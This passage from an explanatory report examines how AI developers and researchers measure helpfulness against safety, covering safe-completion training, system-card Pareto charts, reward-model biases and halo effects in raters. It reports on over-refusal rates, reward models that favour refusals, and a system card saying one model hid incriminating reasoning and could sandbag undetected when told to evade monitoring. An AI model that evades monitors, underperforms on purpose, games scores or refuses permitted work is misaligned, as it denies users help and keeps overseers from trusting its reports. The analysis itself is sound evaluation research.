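A refusal can earn a high helpfulness score if it includes an explanation and safe alternatives. Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores also prevents high helpfulness from making up for a safety score of 0, which a weighted sum allows. Suppose full instructions for something dangerous score 1 on helpfulness and 0 on safety, and a refusal with useful alternatives scores 0.6 and 1. With 80% of the weight on helpfulness, a weighted sum gives the instructions 0.80 and the refusal 0.68, so training would favour the instructions. Multiplying the scores gives the instructions 0 and the refusal 0.6.

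Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared two models that differed only in safety training, and also o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. An AI grader marked each answer as safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. A flat refusal got 1, general safety advice got 2, and concrete alternatives could get 3.

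In the controlled pair, the new training made the model safer on requests with unclear intent and left safety about the same on harmless and malicious ones. Helpfulness rose slightly on harmless requests and those with unclear intent, and by more than a point on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on requests with unclear intent and 10 on malicious ones, and it was more helpful on all three kinds.

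The large gain on malicious requests depends on the rating scale. Offering a would-be criminal a safer alternative would earn nothing on a scale that counted only whether the model did what the user asked. The grader also tended to label some ambiguous requests as malicious, so part of the gain may come from responses to people with legitimate questions. As with evasiveness in 2022, OpenAI changed what it wanted from a refusal and then measured progress by the new definition. This is reasonable, but it makes the helpfulness axis hard to compare with older ones.

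Averaging helpfulness only over safe answers also makes models harder to compare, because each is rated on a different set of answers. Suppose a model gives 80 safe answers rated 3.5 and 20 flat refusals rated 1, for an average of 3.0. If half of the refusals turn into unsafe answers, they drop out of the average, which rises to 3.2, so the model looks more helpful because it has become less safe. This is unlikely to explain OpenAI's results, because safety mostly held steady or improved, but either score can mislead when read alone.

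For the human evaluation, three to five reviewers compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated the safety of each answer, chose the more helpful one, and then chose the one that better balanced being helpful with avoiding harm overall. They used their own judgement and did not see OpenAI's safety policy.

| Comparison | Safe answers, refusal training | Safe answers, safe completion | More helpful, refusal training | More helpful, safe completion |
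|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness verdicts were ties. Overall, reviewers were much more likely to prefer the models trained with safe completions.

The balance verdict is an ordinary win rate, so on its own it could have hidden a loss of safety or helpfulness. Separate ratings of the same answers show that the preferred model was ahead on both attributes on average, so the verdict adds little here. It would be more informative for a pair in which each model led on one attribute, such as Mu and colleagues' helpfulness-only model and the one with human safety labels. Reviewers' choices between those two would show how many needless refusals they would accept for a given gain in safety.

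In the controlled pair, the AI grader also found that safe-completion training made the model slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, a loss that doesn't appear in the overall verdict or the average safety score. The reviewers, whose prompts covered the same topic with all kinds of intent, preferred that model overall. This is close to the case that the academic checkpoint studies lacked, in which a language model wins on overall preference while a separate score falls. The evidence is weak, though, because the loss was small and came from a different grader and sample than the preference did. Yuan and colleagues also argue that the additional failures were probably less severe, and a count of unsafe answers doesn't measure severity.

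OpenAI measured the severity of unsafe answers separately from the safety rate. On prompts about biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. Two models with the same safety rate could differ this much in the potential harm of their unsafe answers.

### System cards in late 2026

Developers now report most of these results in system cards, the documents on testing that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes a "Safety Pareto chart". It plots how often a model handles harmful requests safely against how helpful it is on legitimate ones. Astra scores higher than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 on both measures, so it dominates them on this chart. The card also has tables of safety scores by category.

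OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeats the result as one of its main points, calling it a "Pareto improvement" in safely completing unsafe requests and avoiding unnecessary refusals. That is true of the two axes in the chart, but Astra would no longer dominate its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, if monitorability were a third axis. The same overview reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. It has more control over its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests that told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection. OpenAI still finds Astra better aligned overall.

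Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also from September, uses separate tables. The two names refer to one model with different safeguards. Anthropic tested it on clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests in seven languages, both through the API without instructions and on claude.ai, where a system prompt gives the model safety instructions.

| Model | Harmless responses, API | Over-refusal, API | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
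|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 99.54% | 0.59% |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% | 0.03% | – | – |

The combined tables favor different models in the two settings. Through the API, Fable 5.1 is on the front only because its over-refusal rate is 0% and Fable 5's is 0.01%, while its rate of harmful responses is about 74% higher. If differences of up to 0.05 points in over-refusal are ignored, Fable 5 dominates it. On claude.ai, the two models are equally harmless within the margin of error and Fable 5.1 refuses about 40% fewer benign requests, so Fable 5.1 is better.

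The system prompt also creates a trade-off within each model. It makes Fable 5.1 much safer but raises its over-refusal rate from zero to 0.34%, so neither version, with or without the prompt, dominates the other. A chart with one point per model would omit one of these versions.

Much of Fable 5.1's loss through the API came from questions about illegal drugs. The model tended to refuse the request but then give related practical details. In one case it declined to give an injection dose but explained how to make injecting safer. Anthropic grades such answers strictly and counted many of them as harmful even when they discouraged drug use. A grader that rewards constructive alternatives might well rate some of them as safe and helpful, so the same answers could score differently on the two companies' plots.

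Over-refusal rates this close to zero can differ only slightly between models, but harder prompts can still reveal larger differences. Anthropic found that on cybersecurity tasks in its coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

Neither company includes earlier checkpoints in these comparisons. OpenAI's chart compares released models, and Anthropic tested only the final snapshot, although it takes others during training and has a version trained only to be helpful. The comparisons show that Fable 5.1 is less harmless than Fable 5 when tested through the API, but they don't show whether the loss appeared early or late in training, or whether an earlier checkpoint had avoided it.

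Both companies have since released more models. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum to the Astra card for GPT-6.1 Terra, and Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders can send their own prompts to a released model, but they can't reproduce the companies' scores without the original prompts, answers and graders. OpenAI's main safety tests consist of conversations modelled on real use and chosen because existing models handled them badly. The error rates therefore don't show how often users encounter these failures, and older models may look worse partly because the tests target their weaknesses.

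An outsider can't combine a developer's cards into a history of its trade-offs. OpenAI warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable because its policies, graders and datasets change, and that scores for older models may come from later versions of those models. Anthropic's scores for older models also change between cards as it updates its tests. Each card can still support a comparison between the models it includes.

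Mistakes are also hard for outside readers to find. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, almost three weeks after publishing them, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. If a similar mistake had affected the safety chart, readers would not have had the data to notice it.

The largest gap between the published scores and users' experience may come from safeguards outside the model. Anthropic ran the tests in its two tables without the classifiers that block risky requests in production. In those tests, Fable 5's over-refusal rate through the API was 0.01%. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that the released product refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions when Vals AI, an independent testing company, evaluated it. On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, evaluators found that the product refused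 about 35% of tasks and passed them to a weaker model.

These figures are not directly comparable, because the benchmarks concentrate on specialised questions, some of which may have dangerous uses. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers block some harmless requests, and reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers do so less often than Fable 5's did at launch. But a biologist deciding which product to use would learn very little from an over-refusal rate of 0.01%. To help that biologist choose, the developer would need to plot the model and its safeguards together and measure over-refusal on the questions biologists ask.

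## Re-scoring the same answers with different attribute models

Research groups have kept the answers behind their own Pareto fronts, and most of their attribute models are public, so they can score the same answers with different attribute models and redraw the fronts. Outsiders can't do this for a company's chart because they don't have the answers. The absolute scores aren't comparable across attribute models, because each model has its own scale. But the language models, prompts and answers stay the same, so any change in the methods' relative positions must come from the attribute models.

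### The MAESTRO fronts under new attribute models

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues re-scored the answers from their comparison of MAESTRO with other methods. They replaced the two GPT-2 large reward models, one for harmlessness and one for helpfulness, with reward models that no method had trained against. MAESTRO still had the outermost front on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF. Rewards-in-Context (RiC) fell well inside the fronts of the methods trained by reinforcement learning.

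They attribute RiC's fall to its training on answers labelled with the reward models' scores, which teaches it to reproduce whatever earned those scores, including any quirks. This is plausible, but methods that use PPO also optimise directly for scores from the same reward models, so they could exploit quirks too. Broken answers could also explain the fall. Gu and colleagues found many from RiC in their own test, and the new reward models may penalise them more than the old ones did.

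The result is stronger evidence that MAESTRO leads than that the rankings changed. On BeaverTails, RiC already had the smallest hypervolume of the five methods under the original reward models, so its rank stayed the same when it fell further behind. Lee and colleagues show the new fronts only as plots, so it is hard to tell how much of its lead MAESTRO kept. They also re-scored only harmlessness and helpfulness, so the humour fronts still depend on a single classifier.

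### A harmlessness score that rises with refusals

On HH-RLHF, the re-scoring also exposed a fault in the original harmlessness model. When the preference weights favoured harmlessness, the trained models refused safe questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original harmlessness model scored these refusals positively, while the new one scored them negatively.

A change of sign means little by itself, because reward scores have no natural zero. The shape of the fronts is better evidence. Moving weight towards harmlessness should lower helpfulness somewhat and raise harmlessness. Under the new reward models, it instead lowered both scores across the harmlessness-heavy half of every method's HH-RLHF front. Balanced settings therefore dominated the settings that had looked safest on the original plot.

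Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, found the same fault in their own reward models. They trained six language models, including GPT-2 large, on HH-RLHF's helpfulness comparisons, its harmlessness comparisons or both. They then gave each reward model pairs of answers in which one was clearly better. The table shows how often the GPT-2 large versions scored the better answer higher, where chance is 50%.

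| Test pairs | Helpfulness model | Harmlessness model | Model trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, where refusing is better | 11% | 99% | 88% |
| Harmless requests with alarming words, where answering is better | 91% | 3% | 60% |
| Ordinary instructions, with a strong and a weak answer | 81% | 8% | 86% |
| Instructions where the worse answer looks good but fits a slightly different request | 20% | 75% | 18% |

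The harmlessness model scored the refusal higher for 99% of harmful requests and 97% of harmless ones, so on these tests it measured refusal rather than harmlessness. Using a larger model didn't help, since the biggest, with 1.7 billion parameters, got 99.8% of the harmful requests right but only 4.4% of the harmless ones. The training data is a more likely cause than model size. Bai and colleagues reported that Anthropic's early crowdworkers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful prompts, so a reward model could fit such comparisons well by favouring refusals whatever the request.

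An experiment on the reward models' internals supports this explanation. Tanwar and Atanasova switched off the 10% of neurons most active on harmlessness data. Averaged over their harmlessness models, accuracy fell by 27 points on harmful requests and rose by the same amount on harmless ones. These equal and opposite changes suggest that both results came from a general tendency to score refusals higher, with little regard to whether the request was dangerous.

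The helpfulness model also has a serious fault. It scored the better answer higher only 20% of the time when the worse answer was well written but addressed a slightly different request. A language model could therefore score higher on the helpfulness axis by sounding thorough without doing what the user asked.

Lee and colleagues treat BeaverTails as the cleaner comparison because its prompts are genuinely harmful and refusing them is correct. The fault is therefore less damaging there, but harder to notice, since a model that refuses everything will look harmless. Some BeaverTails prompts are fairly innocent, though, such as the question about hunting that MAESTRO refused when harmlessness had all the weight.

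### Whether the attributes conflict or only their scores

Part of the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness may therefore come from the attribute models. On the harmful requests in the table, the helpfulness model scored the answer higher in 89% of pairs and the harmlessness model scored the refusal higher in 99%, so they disagreed on at least 88% of pairs. The two goals do conflict on these requests, because full compliance would be dangerous. But the models also disagreed on at least 88% of the harmless requests, for which a good answer is both helpful and harmless, and on at least 73% of ordinary instructions. A front drawn with these two models would show a steep trade-off even on prompts where helpfulness and harmlessness don't conflict.

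To measure this kind of disagreement, Lee and colleagues scored answers from the SFT model, which had not yet been trained on any of the rewards. They counted how often two attribute models put a pair of answers in the same order. Two unrelated sets of scores would agree on 50% of pairs.

| Dataset | Attribute models | Same order | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.0% | −0.65 |
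| BeaverTails | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.1% | −0.66 |
| BeaverTails | Humour and helpfulness | 35.6% | −0.43 |
| HH-RLHF | Humour and helpfulness | 38.3% | −0.35 |
| Reddit summaries | Summary quality and faithfulness | 43.6% | −0.19 |
| Reddit summaries | Replacement summary model and faithfulness | 43.8% | −0.19 |

The harmlessness and helpfulness models' scores conflict about equally often on both datasets, although Lee and colleagues consider refusal correct on one dataset and often wrong on the other. One would expect this if the harmlessness model rewards refusals in general.

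The conflict between humour and helpfulness may come largely from length. MAESTRO's prompt describes humour as brief and casual, in line with the classifier, and helpfulness as thorough and rich in facts. A long, funny and informative answer would score poorly on humour, so the front can't show whether being funny makes an answer less helpful.

A simple calculation shows how disagreement between attribute models shapes a front. Suppose a language model writes ten answers to each prompt and returns the one with the highest weighted score. Both scores follow normal distributions with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. Choosing by helpfulness alone gives an average helpfulness of 1.54 and an average harmlessness of $1.54\rho$. With equal weights, both averages are

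$$1.54\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

| Correlation | Helpfulness, all weight on it | Harmlessness, all weight on helpfulness | Each score, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.65 | 1.54 | −1.00 | 0.64 |
| −0.20 | 1.54 | −0.31 | 0.97 |
| +0.50 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.33 |

The first row seems to show a severe conflict between attributes, and the last row a mild one. A research team could turn one row's results into another's by replacing an attribute model, without changing the language model.

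The choice of reward model can matter a lot. In Lee and colleagues' summarisation task, MAESTRO's front shrank to a single point when they replaced the original summary reward model with the OpenAssistant one, which is built on the language model DeBERTa. They did more than re-score the same summaries, because the language models trained on the new reward and wrote new summaries.

They attribute the collapse to the lack of conflict between the two attribute models. But the original pair conflicted just as little, with agreement of 43.6% against 43.8% for the new pair. Nearly independent scores also don't have to reduce the front to a single point. In the calculation above, a correlation of −0.20 still gives a front from (1.54, −0.31) to (−0.31, 1.54). The scale of the new reward may have mattered more. If it varied much more than the faithfulness score, it would have determined which summary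 scored higher at almost every weighting.

Whatever the cause, swapping the attribute model didn't change the goal of producing summaries that are both good and faithful. If a trade-off nearly vanishes after such a swap, we need more evidence before attributing it to the attributes themselves.

### How accurate the usual attribute models are

Many of the academic fronts use reward models built on GPT-2 large, a 2019 model with about 774 million parameters. Researchers had no standard way to compare reward models until *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench. Each prompt in RewardBench has two answers, one of which people have verified as better, and the benchmark measures how often a reward model scores that answer higher.

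Lambert and colleagues tested more than 80 reward models, and the best averaged 89%. Some distinguished harmful from harmless requests well, and the best of these scored the right response higher for 100% of the harmful requests and 87% of the harmless ones with alarming words. Others tended to score refusals higher for both kinds of request, and a third group tended to score answers higher for both. These rankings are now out of date, but the same test would have revealed the yogurt problem before anyone trained a model.

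Accuracy on ordinary human comparisons is lower. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on older preference datasets at 60–70%, because annotators often disagree. Tanwar and Atanasova's GPT-2 large models reached 69% on unseen helpfulness comparisons and 72% on harmlessness ones. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) tested the public GPT-2 large models used for many fronts and reported HH-RLHF accuracies of 64% for the helpfulness model, 62% for the harmlessness model and 72% for the OpenAssistant model. These figures are hard to interpret because the test mixed helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and the paper describes all three models as having trained on the mixed dataset first.

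An accuracy of 64% can be enough for drawing fronts if the errors are random. Suppose one language model's answers are better than another's by the same amount on every prompt, but the attribute model orders only 64% of the pairs correctly because of random error. Over 500 prompts, the difference between the average scores would be about eight times its standard error. Systematic errors are much more dangerous because averaging over more prompts doesn't reduce them.

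In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for systematic errors in four reward models close to the state of the art and in the OpenAssistant model that Lee and colleagues had swapped in. To test for length bias, they compared incorrect solutions to school maths problems with concise correct ones of similar length, then with correct ones more than twice as long. The OpenAssistant model did no better than chance when the correct solution was concise but usually chose it when it was long, so its choices seem to have depended on length rather than correctness. On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to the original benchmark, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.61 with length.

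Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and penalised long solutions, apparently because their developers had overcorrected. Replacing an old reward model with a newer one could therefore make a method that writes long answers look worse even if its answers are just as helpful.

All five models were also biased against admissions of uncertainty, scoring a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with one. Adding the same admission to correct answers reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The models also favoured answers that agreed with the user. They switched to the user's wrong suggestion on between 24% and 63% of the questions they got right without a hint.

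Fein and colleagues also found that scores depend on which language model's writing an answer resembles. They measured how typical each answer was of a particular language model, relative to others, and correlated this with the answer's reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 in absolute value for some language models. This is a particular problem for fronts that compare models from different families, because a familiar style could be mistaken for greater helpfulness.

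### Strong and weak attribute models for images

Image generation offers a clearer test of how attribute models of different quality score the same outputs. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first measured how often each of four reward models predicted people's choices between two images. They then trained an image generator on one reward at a time and used all four models to compare its images with the original generator's. The table shows the results for two of the trained generators.

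| Reward model | Accuracy on people's choices | Win rate after training on HPS | Win rate after training on HP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60% | 37% | 44% |
| HPS | 73% | 88% | 57% |
| ICT | 88% | 50% | 52% |
| HP | 88% | 42% | 90% |

HPS and HP are both meant to measure which images people prefer. The generator trained on HPS scored much higher than the original on HPS but lower on HP. Training on HP, the more accurate of the two, raised both scores.

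Human experts preferred images from a generator trained with Ba and colleagues' own method to the original generator's images 76% of the time, to the HPS-trained generator's 74% of the time and to the HP-trained generator's 61% of the time. If these choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the HPS-trained generator would beat the original about 53% of the time, and the HP-trained generator would beat it about 67% of the time. The 53% is far below the 88% win rate measured with HPS, so people seem to have noticed little of that improvement. This estimate is rough because the experts saw a different set of prompts.

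Two reward models that predict people's choices accurately can still disagree after training. When Ba and colleagues trained only on CLIP, which scores how well an image matches its description, the ICT score rose by 6.2% over 400 steps and the HP score fell by 4.4%, even though ICT and HP had predicted people's choices almost equally well. The conflict had barely appeared by step 200, when CLIP had risen by 3.4% but the other three scores had moved by less than 0.3%. Lee and colleagues' agreement test used answers from before preference training, so it could miss a conflict of this kind.

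Ba and colleagues also counted the images that scored higher than the original generator's on all four reward models. Only 8% did after training on HPS, compared with 17% after training with their own method. This count is a useful addition to a Pareto front, because the average can rise on every axis even if few individual outputs improve on all of them.

### Kinds of distortion

These cases fit a simple model. Suppose a language model's average score on one axis is

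$$s = c + a + b f$$

Here $a$ is the true level of the attribute, $c$ is a constant that depends on the attribute model, and $f$ is some other feature of the answers, such as their length or how often they are refusals. The bias $b$ says how much the attribute model rewards that feature. The difference between two language models is then

$$s_1 - s_2 = (a_1 - a_2) + b\,(f_1 - f_2)$$

The constant cancels out. The bias matters only if the two models differ in the feature, and training tends to create such differences because adding a rewarded feature is an easy way to raise the score.

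| Distortion | When it happens | Effect on the front | Example or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | Only $c$ changes | The whole front moves and all comparisons stay the same | Lambert and colleagues found that few reward models centre their scores on zero |
| Rotation | One axis has a bias | The axis partly measures something else | The OpenAssistant model's scores rise with length; nobody has re-scored the humour fronts |
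| False conflict | The axes have opposite biases for one feature | A trade-off appears where the attributes have none | Refusals of harmless questions raise harmlessness and lower helpfulness |
| False harmony | The axes share a bias | Both scores rise although neither attribute improves | No study covered here has shown this by re-scoring a language-model front |
| Reversal of ranking | The bias outweighs the true difference | The worse model comes out ahead | The HPS-trained generator wins under HPS and loses under HP |

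False harmony is the hardest of these to notice because the plot shows the improvement people hoped for. The bias against admitting uncertainty could cause it. If the reward models for helpfulness and honesty both favour direct answers, a language model can raise both scores by dropping caveats, including ones it should have kept.

Re-scoring answers with a second attribute model reveals only the difference between the two models' biases. Suppose one helpfulness model adds 0.010 points per word and another adds 0.008. A language model whose answers are 50 words longer gains 0.5 points from the first and 0.4 from the second. Re-scoring would reduce its lead by only 0.1 points, and the other 0.4 would look like real helpfulness because it also appears under the held-out model.

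Reward models are likely to share biases like this because they often have common origins. Three of the five that Fein and colleagues tested came from a single training pipeline, and many others were trained on the same public comparisons. Since all five rewarded unjustified confidence, a front drawn with any one of them could be wrong about honesty even if re-scoring with the other four gave a similar front.

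When two attribute models disagree, re-scoring doesn't show which one is right. The yogurt case was easy to settle because anyone can see the question is harmless. If two helpfulness models disagreed about the right amount of detail in a medical answer, someone would have to find out what patients need.

Re-scoring also can't show the best front attainable under the new attribute models, because no method trained on them. A method that falls behind might have done well if it had trained on them, so the test measures how well gains carry over from one set of attribute models to another.

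Researchers can test for a known bias without finding an independent attribute model. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal representations of long correct answers and of concise ones, and took the difference as a direction $p$ of length 1. They then removed that direction from the representation $h$ of every new answer before calculating its score:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

This correction cut the OpenAssistant model's correlation with length from 0.61 to 0.07. Across the five models, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 barely changed, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Scoring the answers behind a front before and after the correction would show how much of each method's lead came from length. The correction also reduced the bias against uncertainty, but Fein and colleagues couldn't use it to reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right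 ones or causing other losses.

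## Human ratings and whether attributes can be told apart

Most attribute models learn from ratings by people who score or compare answers on a named attribute, and correcting a model for a known bias, such as length, doesn't correct those ratings. A front with separate axes for helpfulness and harmlessness relies on the raters having judged the two separately. If they mostly recorded how good each answer seemed overall, both axes measure nearly the same thing.

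### What people rate and what they choose

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people from 75 countries how much various attributes of AI answers mattered to them. Each participant then held about six conversations. Up to four language models from a pool of 21 answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. Afterwards, participants rated the best answer on factuality, fluency, helpfulness, safety, creativity, range of viewpoints and fit with their own values, and said how much each attribute had influenced their choice.

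Kirk and colleagues found that ratings of factuality, fluency and helpfulness were positively correlated. But they averaged each person's ratings over all conversations before correlating them, so part of the correlation may come from raters who give high marks for everything.

For most attributes, people who gave the chosen answer a high rating also tended to say that the attribute had influenced their choice, but this link was much weaker for safety. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) gives averages calculated from the same data, which are consistent with this. Chosen answers scored 85 on safety, the highest of the seven attributes, but safety scored only 72 as a reason for choosing, behind helpfulness and fluency (83 each) and factuality (79).

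People may still care a lot about safety, but they can't use it to choose between four answers that are all safe. Kirk and colleagues similarly suggest that the survey answers predicted so little about the conversations because many topics raised no safety concern and some people may overstate their concern when asked in the abstract.

A reward model or AI judge fitted to overall choices like these has few examples of how much safety should count, so it could easily give safety too little weight. A model could then score higher on a win rate that is supposed to include safety while becoming less safe, as in the earlier example of a weighted judge. This could happen even if the people who made the original choices would have objected strongly to the model's answers.

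### Three measures of the same attribute

Chen and colleagues used the PRISM data to test whether people reward the attributes they say they value. They analysed 29,347 answers from the 21 models, rated by 1,396 participants. Because most people call factuality and helpfulness very important, they converted each person's survey answers into relative priorities. They then measured each attribute in three ways:

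- A text proxy is a simple feature of the answer. The number of cautionary phrases stands for safety, for example, and the density of numbers and capitalised words stands for factuality.
- A composite is a weighted sum of twelve text features, with the weights fitted to people's ratings of the attribute.
- A profile is the average rating that other participants gave, on that attribute, to the model that wrote the answer.

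The coefficients below, averaged over the seven attributes, show how closely people's priorities matched their ratings. A coefficient of 1 means that when a person's priority for an attribute is one standard deviation higher, a standard-sized increase in that attribute raises their rating by one point more.

| Measure of the attribute | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | 0.00 | 0.09 |
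| Composite | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Profile from other people's ratings | 0.85 | 0.23 |

The profiles show that people do reward what they say they value, at least somewhat. With text proxies alone, the researchers would have concluded that they don't. The proxies seem to have failed because they didn't match what people perceived. Cautionary phrases had almost no relation to perceived safety, whereas longer answers looked more factual. Even the profile effect is small next to the effect of length, which wasn't mentioned in the survey. A standard-sized increase in length came with 5.6 more rating points.

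The profiles also share a strong common factor, with an average correlation of 0.92 between attributes across the 21 models. If every pair of attributes had exactly that correlation, one factor of general quality would account for 93% of the variation. The models would then lie close to a rising line on a plot of any two of these attributes, and the best one or two would dominate nearly all the others.

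Part of this comes from the choice of models, which ranged from GPT-4 to small models not trained for conversation. A model that can barely hold a conversation will score badly on every attribute. Checkpoints from a single training run differ much less in general quality, so their attributes might be easier to tell apart.

People distinguished the attributes to some extent. When Chen and colleagues removed the common factor, a coefficient of 0.29 remained, compared with 0.93 for the full profiles tested on their own. When they matched each priority with the profile for a different attribute, the average coefficient was −0.06. If the profiles had measured only general quality, the wrong profile would have worked as well as the right one. But the profiles come only from ratings of chosen answers, so they can't show how people perceived the answers they rejected.

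### The halo effect and correlated ratings

Psychologists call it a halo effect when an overall impression influences ratings of particular attributes. For example, an annotator who likes an answer's polished style may rate it as more accurate without checking the facts. A high correlation between attribute ratings doesn't prove a halo effect, though, because good answers often really are good in several ways.

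Datasets in which each answer is rated on several attributes show how strong the correlations are. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset in which about 1,000 annotators rated 21,362 answers from 0 to 4 on five attributes, with at least three annotators per answer. An earlier dataset, *HelpSteer* (2023), used one annotator per answer. The last column gives agreement between annotators as a weighted kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

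| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, 2023 | Correlation with helpfulness, 2024 | Annotator agreement, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

Annotators clearly separated verbosity and complexity from helpfulness, so they weren't giving every attribute the same score. Their ratings for correctness and helpfulness were nearly interchangeable. Much of this overlap is probably real, since a wrong answer rarely helps. Wang and colleagues add that almost all the newer answers were coherent, which left factual accuracy as the main difference between good and bad ones.

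A rough calculation suggests that errors shared between the two ratings also contributed to their correlation. If the annotators' errors on the two attributes were independent, averaging three annotators who agree at 0.79 would limit the correlation between the averages to about 0.92, but the reported correlation is 0.94. The margin is narrow, and the calculation assumes that the published scores are such averages. A halo effect would produce shared errors, as would an annotator who missed a factual error and, in good faith, rated the answer too high on both attributes.

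An invented training run shows how a shared factor can hide a trade-off. Suppose that annotators add a bonus for polish to both ratings.

| Checkpoint | True helpfulness | True harmlessness | Polish | Rated helpfulness | Rated harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Late | 1.5 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 |

The late checkpoint dominates the other two on the rated scores, but on the true scores harmlessness falls from each checkpoint to the next and all three are on the front. Here the annotators are the source of the false harmony described in the previous section.

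The GPT-2 reward models in the previous section had the opposite problem. Their helpfulness and harmlessness scores ranked most pairs of answers in opposite orders. Those models learned from a separate set of comparisons for each attribute, whereas the annotators here scored each answer on every attribute. How much two attributes appear to conflict may therefore depend partly on how a team collects its labels.

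### Confusion in AI judges

AI judges now do much of this rating, and they mix up attributes too. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) reported that AI judges' scores for different qualities of a text correlated with each other more strongly than people's scores did, and found some confusion even in GPT-4.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had four AI judges compare models' answers to 500 difficult requests. The judges scored correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. Correlations were weakest for safety, partly because GPT-3.5 often failed to give a usable safety score. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) found a similar pattern in university assessment, where three AI graders' scores on separate criteria correlated at 0.82 to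 0.99.

Some of this may be genuine, but *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) has more direct evidence of confusion. Judges tended to give similar scores across criteria even when an answer was objectively weaker on some of them.

Feuer and colleagues also tested how well the separate scores explained the overall verdict. The scores accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, but no more than 13% of the variation in DeepSeek-R1-32B's when it judged without reasoning first. If a model's win rate rises with a judge like that, its scores on the five criteria will do little to explain why.

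*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compares halo in AI judges and trained people, using scores from 12 AI judges on 2,377 student essays. It measures halo as the correlation that remains between a judge's scores on different criteria after a statistical model accounts for each essay's quality and the judge's severity. Trained people had also scored two sets of essays. On the first set, the AI judges' median halo was 0.19, and the two human raters' values were 0.36 and 0.47. On the second, the judges' median was 0.37, and the human raters' values were 0.53 and 0.59. The paper finds no credible evidence that AI judges have a stronger halo than trained people, but it leaves the question open because the estimates depend heavily on how they are calculated. When Sunkavalli analysed the same human raters without the AI judges, their values fell to between 0.00 and 0.26.

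AI judges may also share a view of quality that people don't hold. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) studied answers to health questions in three Indian languages, scored for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. They counted how many independent combinations of the four scores were needed to capture 95% of the variation. The count was four for human scores and three or fewer for 11 of the 14 AI judges. The count alone doesn't show that people distinguish four qualities, because random errors in their ratings would raise it too.

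Their agreement results are stronger evidence. On a second dataset, ratings of invented facts had a correlation of 0.35 among five AI judges and 0.36 among people, but only 0.24 between judges and people. On a criterion with checkable requirements, the correlation between judges and people was 0.42, close to the 0.47 among people. Averaging several judges moved the scores towards the judges' common view instead of the human one. Agreement among AI judges is therefore weak evidence that an axis measures what people mean by its label.

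### Remedies and their costs

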